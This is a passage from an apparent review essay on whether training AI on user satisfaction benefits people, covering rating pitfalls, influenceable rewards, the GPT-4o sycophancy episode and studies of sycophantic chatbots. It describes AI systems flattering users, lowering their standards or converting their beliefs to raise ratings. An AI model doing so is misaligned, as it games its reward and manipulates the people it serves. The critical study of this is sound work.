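A rubric still depends on human judgement, because someone has to write it. If it rewards answers that would satisfy the user, the grader has to predict her satisfaction, which may be a poor guide to how well she is doing. It could instead reward answers that are good for her, but then whoever writes it needs a view about what is good for people.

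### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They judged that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values". They also found that 82% used preferences to stand in for values, while 9% based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87% of the papers, which means they treated what people want as a quantity for the system to make as large as possible. In 91%, it wasn't clear whose values were meant.

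The researchers' sampling method probably raised some of these figures. They started from four highly cited papers, including several on learning from human feedback, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Unsurprisingly, research that cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is mostly about preferences. Smart and colleagues themselves say that utility maximisation is an inherent part of training with a reward model. The review covers one influential tradition and doesn't include the recent move towards rubrics.

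The 79% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined value. But they would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had said "no" to 79% of the papers at random. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles.

A separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), supports the general complaint. It searched a large database of computer science research up to November 2023, analysed 172 papers, and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow, when authors defined the term at all. The review concerns a different term, and a single person classified the material, but the sample didn't start from papers on human feedback.

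For many tasks, engineers can make a chatbot more helpful without defining human values. They don't need a theory of well-being to learn that raters prefer code that runs to code that crashes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the reliance on preferences but accepts reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh the relevant considerations against one another. Jayamma's question about promotion is harder. One rater may choose the answer that keeps her job safe, while another chooses the one that takes her unfair treatment seriously. A reward model trained on their choices would combine two views about what matters in her life, although neither rater has stated one.

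### Ratings, comparisons and statements

Suppose Jayamma has used the chatbot for a month. After one conversation she rates her satisfaction 8 out of 10. On another day it offers two drafts of a letter to the foreman, and she chooses the more flattering one. She has also told it, "I want you to be honest, even when I won't like it." In each case she has expressed something about what she wants, and developers could easily treat all three as measurements of the same thing.

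A widely used model of choice, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the value the person expects from the option and β is how reliably she chooses the better one. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers have extended the model from actions to comparisons, stated goals and ordinary sentences, so they can treat any of these as evidence about one *U*. But each kind of evidence relies on different assumptions about the person.

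Developers who compare a user's rating of 8 with her later rating, or with another user's, have to assume that both ratings were given by the same standard and with the same use of the scale. Her 8 also rates the conversation, not her life. She may have enjoyed complaining about her foreman to an AI that agreed with her.

A person comparing two options doesn't need to decide what counts as good enough. But developers have to assume that she knows what both options would be like and that, apart from random mistakes, she chooses the better one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes aren't random. The wording of the options affects people's choices, and people often settle for something satisfactory instead of looking for the best.

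She may also have no settled preference. Suppose she is torn between a frank letter and a tactful one, and chooses each half the time. The formula gives them equal scores. If the chatbot then improves the tactful letter slightly, its score should rise, and the formula predicts that she will start to favour it. But she may still be torn, because she values frankness and tact and has no common unit for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. If so, her choice may depend on which reason occurred to her first.

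A user who states her values can also give the reason for her preference. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses philosophers' distinction between thin concepts, such as "good" and "bad", and thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "honest", which describe as well as evaluate. A user's choice between two letters shows only which one she thinks is better, but if she says that the other is dishonest, developers learn something that applies to letters nobody has written yet. This works only if she knows what she cares about and means the same thing by "honest" as the developers do. She may also value things beyond her own well-being. For example, she might want the chatbot to refuse to help her lie even when the lie would benefit her.

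When Jayamma asks for honesty and then chooses a flattering letter, the system has to decide how to interpret the conflict. An economist might trust her choice, because stating a preference commits her to nothing. Li cites research on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, but also points out that circumstances can constrain people's actions. Jayamma may have chosen the flattering letter because the foreman punishes frankness. If so, her choice is evidence of how the foreman behaves, and she meant what she said about honesty.

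### Why more ratings don't solve the problem

Suppose a government trains an AI system on people's reports of how satisfied they are, and uses it to decide whom to help first. Assume each person's report equals the outcome, meaning how well their life is going, minus the standard they judge it by. Ravi's outcome is 4 and his standard is 3, so he reports +1. Helen's outcome is 8 and her standard is 9, so she reports −1. A system that treats these reports as well-being ranks Ravi as better off and helps Helen first, even though her life is going better than his.

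A strict life satisfaction theorist could say the system made no mistake, though Sumner would first ask whether the two judgements were informed and autonomous. According to the other theories, the system helped someone whose life was already going twice as well as the other person's.

Collecting more reports from Ravi won't tell the government his outcome or his standard. If it asks him a thousand times, random errors will average out and it will know precisely that his report is +1. But an outcome of 4 with a standard of 3 gives the same report as an outcome of 9 with a standard of 8, and adding the same number to both always leaves the report unchanged. Asking more people doesn't help either, because each new person adds one report and two unknowns, their outcome and their standard.

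Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. It would remain even if the AI system were much more capable. A capable system might well guess that Ravi's life isn't going well from other things it knows about him, such as the damp in his flat. But if developers train it to predict his report, the right prediction is +1, and training rewards it for using what it knows about the damp to predict that number.

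A person's choices can also fit more than one explanation of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out some absurd ones. Someone who walks to work every morning may want to be there and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to be anywhere else and be systematically bad at it. In the choice model, changing the sign of both β and *U* leaves β × *U* the same, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. People reject the second explanation because of what they already believe about people.

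The government therefore needs information from outside the reports. As a calibration question, it could ask Ravi and Helen to rate the same described life. Suppose that life's outcome is 6. Ravi would rate it 6 − 3, or +3, and Helen would rate it 6 − 9, or −3. Ravi rates his own life two points below the described one, and Helen rates hers two points above it. These differences don't depend on their standards, so the system can use them to rank Ravi's and Helen's lives correctly, even without knowing that the described life's outcome is 6.

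Like any correction based on this kind of calibration question, this one fails if Ravi expects less for himself than for a stranger. The government could also measure some of the outcome directly, by recording people's moods during the day or inspecting their health and housing. It would then have to decide how much each of these matters, which no number of satisfaction reports can settle. If the system assumed that everyone has the same standard, it would reach the wrong answer in this case.

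### What comparisons add and what they miss

Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If Ravi compares his present life, at 4, with one he could have, at 6, he subtracts the same standard, 3, from both and reports +1 and +3. The difference is two points whatever his standard is. This is why a colostomy patient can be satisfied with his life and still show that he would prefer a normal bowel. A system that learned from Ravi's comparisons could discover that he wants a better flat, even though his rating suggests he has no complaints.

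But comparisons don't show that Ravi is worse off than Helen. He prefers an option scored 6 to one scored 4, and she prefers an option scored 9 to one scored 8. The formula uses only the differences between each person's scores, so adding 10 to all of Helen's scores wouldn't change its predictions about her choices. The government couldn't tell from these comparisons whom to help first, even if it knew what each of them wants.

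People can also compare only the options they are given. An employer's AI system that asks Jayamma to choose between two shifts won't learn that she would rather have equal pay. When a chatbot writes both of the answers that a rater compares, the rater can't choose a better one. Smart and colleagues complain that in many preference datasets, raters choose the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

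Even when an option is on the list, a person judges it by how she imagines it. Suppose Jayamma's present job is worth 4 to her and a promotion would be worth 7. The formula predicts that she will choose the promotion 95% of the time. But if she has never met a woman with such a job and imagines it as dull, worth only 3, the formula predicts that she will choose it 27% of the time. Developers who assume that her mistakes are random will conclude that the promotion is worth a point less to her than her present job, and more comparisons will make them more confident in this wrong conclusion.

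Li, citing Sen, gives adaptive preferences as one reason why satisfying people's preferences may not make them better off. Asking people to compare two options removes the effect of a low standard, which applies to both, but not the effect of a low opinion of the one they can't have. Comparisons would therefore reveal what Ravi is missing if he just expects little, but not what Elster's fox is missing, because the fox has decided that the grapes are sour. Telling Jayamma what the promoted workers do all day might correct her opinion of the job, but someone would first have to suspect that it was wrong.

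In chatbot training, the person who compares the answers usually isn't the one who will live with the advice. Smart and colleagues quote the researchers who trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to follow instructions. Those researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. A rater who has never worked anywhere like the kiln might prefer the answer that tells Jayamma to arrange a meeting with her manager. That advice is sensible in most offices, but the foreman might dismiss her for taking it.

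## Does raising users' satisfaction leave them better off?

Developers could ask Jayamma to rate the chatbot's answers herself, instead of relying on raters who know nothing about the kiln. But the chatbot would then be advising her while learning from her ratings, and its advice can change how she rates. It can raise her satisfaction by improving her situation or by lowering the standard she judges it by.

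### A damp flat

Nadia rents a damp flat from a slow landlord. Her city offers tenants a chatbot, and its developers train it on how satisfied tenants say they are with their housing. Suppose again that a person's report equals the outcome minus her standard. Nadia's flat is a 4 and her standard is 7, so she reports −3.

The chatbot has ten conversations with her. If it helps her photograph the damp, write to the landlord and request an inspection, the outcome rises by one point for every five conversations. If it tells her that old buildings are always damp and that many people would be glad of her flat, her standard falls by one point for every two conversations. If all ten conversations are about the flat, the outcome reaches 6 and she reports −1. If all ten are about her expectations, her standard falls to 2 and she reports +2, although the walls are just as damp. With an even split,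 she reports +0.5. Training on her reports therefore favours spending all ten conversations on her expectations.

The chatbot can do this without anyone designing it to, and without any concept of Nadia's standard. Training makes answers more likely if they tend to precede high ratings, and in this case soothing answers do so more than practical ones. The result depends on how many conversations each approach takes to gain a point. If the landlord were so helpful that one conversation about repairs was enough, the same training would make practical answers more likely, and the flat would get repaired.

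Lowering someone's standard isn't always bad for them. A chatbot that helped a patient with a permanent ostomy to expect a different kind of life might leave him better off. If nobody could do anything about the damp, reassurance might be the best thing to offer Nadia too. But a system trained only on satisfaction would offer the same reassurance to a tenant whose landlord would send a builder if she asked.

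### Rewards that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat this problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step, a system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The system tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. If Nadia's reward function were fixed, her standard would stay at 7 whatever the chatbot told her.

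Their own model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, drops this assumption. It adds a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both θ and the state of the world. Because the reward depends on θ, the same person can score the same event differently before and after the system has influenced her, and the designers have to decide which score counts.

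Let *R*(*t*, θ) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step *t*. Over *H* steps, starting from step 0, a system could maximise any of these totals:

- *R*(0, θ₀) + *R*(1, θ₀) + *R*(2, θ₀) + …, which judges every step by her earlier preferences, from before the system did anything;
- *R*(0, θ₀) + *R*(1, θ₁) + *R*(2, θ₂) + …, which judges each step by her preferences at that step;
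- *R*(0, θ_H) + *R*(1, θ_H) + *R*(2, θ_H) + …, which judges every step by the preferences she ends up with.

### Whose preferences should count?

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 before he is converted and at +100 afterwards. If his present preferences count at each step, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Its total is positive after three steps and reaches +800 after ten. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, even though he didn't want it to.

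Counting only Bob's later preferences makes this worse. Once converted, Bob approves even of the step that converted him, so converting him is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback works similarly. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by persuading or flattering them, or by hiding information.

Counting Bob's earlier preferences protects him if he starts out as his natural self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped believing them by chance, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot and a user called Charlie. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when the chatbot learns his preferences, the chatbot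 may keep encouraging them, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

A system can also change a person by serving his earlier preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will dislike the life and rate each step of it −10. An assistant that counts only his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, no matter how much he dislikes it.

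An alternative is to judge the system by what the person would have wanted if it had never existed. This avoids fixing his preferences at a single moment, but it leaves no room for the system to help him want better things than he would have wanted anyway. It wouldn't help Derek either, because without the assistant he would go on wanting to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

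The mathematics can't show which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson and loves the rest, and most people would say in this case that his later self is the better judge.

Nadia's case is simpler than Bob's. Her standard doesn't affect which of two flats she prefers, so both versions of her would agree that the chatbot should have worked on the flat. The system goes wrong because it compares reports made by different standards, and judging both results by the same standard would correct the mistake. That correction wouldn't work for Bob, because his two selves disagree about what is good. Real conversations could easily change both a user's standard and what they value, since a chatbot that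 talks Nadia into expecting less may also talk her into caring less about her home.

### Looking further ahead

Developers can sometimes help by making a system consider the effects of its actions over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the system a reward now but makes users lose faith in its recommendations. A system that looks further ahead will avoid the clickbait it would choose if it considered only the next click.

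But looking further ahead can also make influence more worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. Suppose the system can get more satisfaction per step, on average, from the changed person than it ever could from the original one. If it looks far enough ahead, maximising the person's present satisfaction at each step always leads it to change them. Persuading Nadia to expect less takes the chatbot some effort this month, but she will give it higher ratings in every month that follows.

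### An update that users liked

No published study shows a chatbot learning to lower people's standards for their own lives. There is much better evidence about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Flattery can raise satisfaction without changing a person's standard. Clara, the complacent violinist, could keep a high standard and still be delighted with her playing if a chatbot kept telling her she met it.

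On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

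Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

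This is a company's early account of its own mistake, not an experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it doesn't say how much the thumbs data contributed. Still, the episode shows that users' approval can outweigh a correct suspicion that something is wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where flattery annoys people after a while, as clickbait does, but it wouldn't help Nadia, who would still be satisfied years later.

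### Do people rate flattery highly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI systems side with the user and how this affects people. They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. One set contained 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

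The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them a version that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did. They were about 10% less willing to apologise, try to put things right or change their own behaviour. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

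The other two experiments used imaginary disputes taken from the forum and found larger effects, with willingness to make amends 28% lower in one and 21% lower in the other. In one of these experiments, participants who believed a person had written the flattering reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI system, but it affected both groups' views of the dispute equally.

If developers trained a model on these ratings, they would be rewarding it for making people less willing to apologise. But the experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral answers, but participants often took them as approval.

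We also don't know how many participants the flattery left worse off. Forum users had judged the behaviour in the imaginary disputes to be wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Even if a participant did owe an apology, withholding it might be wrong without being bad for him, like Korva's decision about meat. Losing a friendship would usually be bad for him, but the experiment ended before that could happen.

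### Approval of conversations that may weaken judgement

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead users to act against their own values. For example, some users asked for complete messages to send to a partner and seemed to send them word for word.

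Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, or adopted moral judgements that weren't really theirs, the ratings were well below average. Many of these users said they regretted it, and a typical remark about a message the chatbot had drafted was "it wasn't me". When there were signs that users had come to believe something false, the ratings were still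 above average.

The ratings therefore reflected only the harm that users had noticed. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of harm. The comparison is also limited because only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, but someone who asks a chatbot what to text his sister may just be busy.

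Another of their tests is more reassuring. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into answers that might weaken users' judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose among them. If the reward model had favoured the risky answers, their share should have risen as it chose from more candidates, but the share didn't change substantially. So the reward model didn't have the bias that users' raw ratings would suggest, though it also did little to discourage the risky answers.

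### What happens over several weeks?

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, because uncritical support could do the most harm there.

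Compared with participants who used the neutral version of the chatbot, those who used the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. But they ended up less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them and were no less humble about their own opinions. Their general emotional well-being also did not differ from the neutral group's.

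The researchers suggest that when people feel easily understood by an AI system, they come to expect more from their friends and family. If so, the chatbot changed these people's standards in the opposite direction from Nadia's. Their social lives may have been as good as before, but they may have enjoyed them less because they expected more. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for much of the lower satisfaction. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the size of the gap.

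This drop doesn't prove that people's relationships had got worse, just as Nadia's +2 didn't prove that her flat was dry. The drop was also small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance only as exploratory. Still, people who become dissatisfied with good friends have lost something, and they may eventually see those friends less, though three weeks was too short to find out.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for developers who treat a choice between answers as a judgement of which is more helpful. Still, nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other versions.

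In a British trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to test whether a chatbot's advice benefits them. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that 60% of participants followed even advice about serious personal problems and high-stakes decisions, and that the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice had no significant lasting effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

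Developers would have thought the chatbot a success if they had counted how many people took its advice. But the result doesn't show that the advice was bad, because one conversation may be too little to change how someone's life is going, and advice to retrain for a new career takes longer than a fortnight to help. People also don't follow whatever a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

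Other results are more encouraging. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions of an AI program meant to support students' well-being. Compared with the control group, students who used the program became less lonely over time and felt more that they belonged, but these effects were very small (0.03 to 0.04 in standardised units) and only just statistically significant. Their resilience also increased, while the control group's stayed steady. The trial suggests that an AI system can do people some lasting good if it is designed to, but it doesn't show that training on satisfaction would produce such a system.

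All three experiments on advice and flattery used GPT-4o, now an old model, and two instructed it to flatter people. So they are better evidence of how people respond to flattery than of how much today's chatbots flatter.

### The case against short-term feedback

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that it is short-sighted to train AI systems on what users prefer in the moment and pay too little attention to later consequences. They call this "alignment myopia". They list benefits that users notice at once and harms that may build up over months or years. The harms fall under four aspects of well-being: thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and identity and control over one's life.

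For example, a student who gets a chatbot to write her essay saves an evening and may give it a high rating, but learns less about the subject. A lonely man may find a chatbot comforting and gradually lose patience with people who have needs of their own. Denton and colleagues also expect such changes to add up across society. If people stop working things out for themselves, they may contribute less to the shared knowledge that people and AI systems depend on.

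The paper reviews other people's research, and the evidence for its claims varies a lot. Some comes from long-term studies, such as a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined as they used AI. Some is weaker than the paper's wording implies. Denton and colleagues cite Ibrahim's trial as evidence that AI may weaken people's social connections, but the participants spent as much time with others as before. They also cite Sharma's study as evidence of the erosion of human agency, but it examined conversations one at a time and mostly measured the potential for harm. The paper's claims about whole societies are largely predictions.

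Even the better evidence often shows only that using AI does some harm, not that training on short-term ratings caused it. The cancer specialists might have lost some of their expertise with any tool that did part of their work, however its makers had trained it. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training isn't the only cause, and that it is hard to trace long-term effects to particular features of a model. They also acknowledge benefits, such as relief from loneliness and more confidence in a difficult conversation after practising it with a chatbot. The paper does establish that a rating given at the end of a conversation contains little information about these later effects, good or bad.

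### When satisfaction is a good guide

For many tasks, what satisfies users immediately also benefits them later. If someone asks for a program that sorts her invoices, she can run it and see whether it works. It would be hard for a chatbot to persuade her that she doesn't need them sorted, so the easiest way to satisfy her is to write a good program. Ratings are most reliable when people can check the result themselves and the system can't easily change what they want from it. Personal advice often meets neither condition, because the user may not learn for months whether it was good, and the conversation itself can affect what she thinks she needs.

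A defender of satisfaction ratings could reply that developers have been asking too early. A man who sends his girlfriend a message that a chatbot wrote may be pleased with it on Monday and regret it by Friday. If developers had asked him on Friday, his rating would have counted against the message. The British trial supports this reply, since the advice looked less helpful when people were asked about their well-being two weeks later than when it was judged by how many people followed it.

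Asking people later lets them report the consequences of advice, but only those they have noticed and can connect with it. Over three weeks, Ibrahim's participants still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. The history of recommendation systems gives some reason to doubt that they would have tired of it after a year. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, but mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the platform, which people can do for years without being better off.

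Asking people later also doesn't help if the system has changed how they judge. Nadia will keep reporting +2 for as long as her standard stays at 2. Developers could ignore her later opinion and go by her original standard, but then they would also have to ignore the opinion of a patient who has sincerely come to terms with a permanent illness. Denton and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism here, since people and cultures disagree about what a good life is.

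Developers can respect Nadia's later opinion and still check what it depends on. Suppose she learns that the tenant upstairs, who has the same landlord, requested an inspection and had the damp treated within a month. If she is angry that the chatbot never mentioned inspections, she was only resigned to the damp, and her +2 was a poor reason to reward the chatbot. If she still doesn't want builders in her kitchen, she may really be content with the flat.

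## What else could an AI system learn from?

Nadia's rating couldn't show whether she was content with her damp flat or had given up on it, but her reaction to the news about her neighbour could. Several proposals for training AI systems would also use evidence other than what people currently say they want. Developers could ask what people would want if they knew more, what they are glad of later, how a good assistant would behave, or how people's lives are going.

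### What people would want if they knew more

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could estimate a person's informed preferences by modelling her as someone who reasons with limited time and knowledge, then working out what she would want without those limits. Besides her choices, the system would need data about her beliefs, such as what Jayamma imagines the promoted workers do all day. A simpler method is to tell people the facts and ask them again.

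Correcting for missing information helps someone who is content only because she is mistaken, but it does little for someone who knows the facts and has adapted to a bad situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people adapt to an oppressive environment, their new preferences aren't better informed than their old ones. A system that only corrects for missing information therefore has no basis for favouring either.

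Informed preferences can also be strange. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life he would rationally choose with full information. Rawls would first look for another explanation. Perhaps the man developed an aversion to people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. But if this is simply the man's nature, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

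Many philosophers think this shows a flaw in the theory. It seems a minor problem for an AI assistant, which could reasonably help a cheerful man count grass. The man who counts grass to avoid people is harder to help. He may know everything about friendship that anyone could tell him and still not want it. Developers could treat his aversion as damage rather than part of his nature only if they already believed that people are better off with friends.

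In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Reading about life as a nun or a soldier doesn't tell you what it would be like for you. You would have to live it and develop the traits it gives people. But traits that help you appreciate one life may stop you from appreciating another. Someone able to appreciate every life might be so unlike you that it's unclear why her preferences should guide yours.

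A practical assistant can avoid most of this difficulty because it needs to supply only a few facts, but its developers must still decide which facts matter. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences can't determine what counts as "full information", and that people who use the idea bring in judgements about human flourishing from elsewhere. Most people would agree that Nadia should know how to request an inspection. It is less obvious that she should see photographs of better flats she can't afford, though these would inform her too.

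### Being glad later

Developers could instead train a system on whether people later endorse or regret what it did. They would have to contact those people again after months or years, but no one would have to imagine what a fully informed person would want.

A lack of regret can mislead, because people become attached to the lives they have. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) discusses cases such as a teenager who has a child too early. As an adult she loves her son and can't wish that she had waited, but this doesn't show that having a baby so young was the better choice. Someone who has adapted to deprivation may also be sincerely glad of things that came with it, such as friends she would never have met otherwise, and a system that learned only from her regrets would then find nothing to correct.

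Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine later endorsement with other limits on how an AI system may change people. They distinguish momentary wants from practical goals, identity and lasting values, and argue that people form all of these partly through the tools they use. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but within five limits:

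- It should not create too much conflict between her momentary wants and her deeper commitments.
- At the end of the period, she should not strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it may correct them where the evidence is good.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

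Developers apply the limit on changing preferences by comparing a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. Suppose they treat Nadia's standard as one of her preferences and cap the difference at one point. Without the first chatbot, her standard would have stayed at 7. The cap would have protected her, because the chatbot could have lowered her standard to 6 but not to 2.

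Suppose a new assistant meets Nadia when her standard is already 2 and would stay there without intervention. Learning about inspections might raise it back to 7, but the same cap would forbid that five-point change. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination, and that preserving a person's agency may then require intervention. Developers could choose another baseline, but they would first have to decide whose preferences reflect harm. They would also need long records of how people's preferences change, and an estimate of how those preferences would have changed without intervention, which nobody can observe.

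### How a good assistant would behave

An accountant's clients might like her to report a smaller profit to the tax office, but their approval wouldn't make her a good accountant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should similarly meet standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. They argue that developers already do something like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. Their choices are therefore evidence about standards for good answers.

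For a general assistant, this approach needs data on how people think an assistant should treat its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It may give her values priority over a passing request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. If Jayamma told such an assistant that she was content at the kiln, it could explain how workers elsewhere had won equal pay and leave the decision to her.

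Learning from the standards of an assistant's role is attractive because people can often agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on what makes a life go well. But the standards of a role can be bad. In the 1950s, many doctors thought it was good practice to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. If most people in Jayamma's district think a good assistant should discourage women from complaining, the standards negotiated there may require it to do so.

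*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, is an example of such standards in use. It distinguishes helpfulness from simply following instructions or pleasing the user. It asks Claude to care about users' deep interests while treating them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It treats reliance as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so she can rely on Claude for it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while encouraging her to have other support in her life.

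The constitution therefore combines what a user would endorse with a judgement about the user's interests. These can conflict, as when a lonely man decides, after careful reflection, that he prefers a chatbot to people, even though this is making him ill. Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good judgement over strict rules, which lets Claude respond to the details of his case but makes its behaviour harder to predict. They also acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

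### Values with reasons attached

When a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Edelman and colleagues think AI systems need "thick models of value", which are structured representations of what people care about and the reasons and social norms behind it. They want these models to distinguish lasting values from addictions and fads, and to distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by outside pressure.

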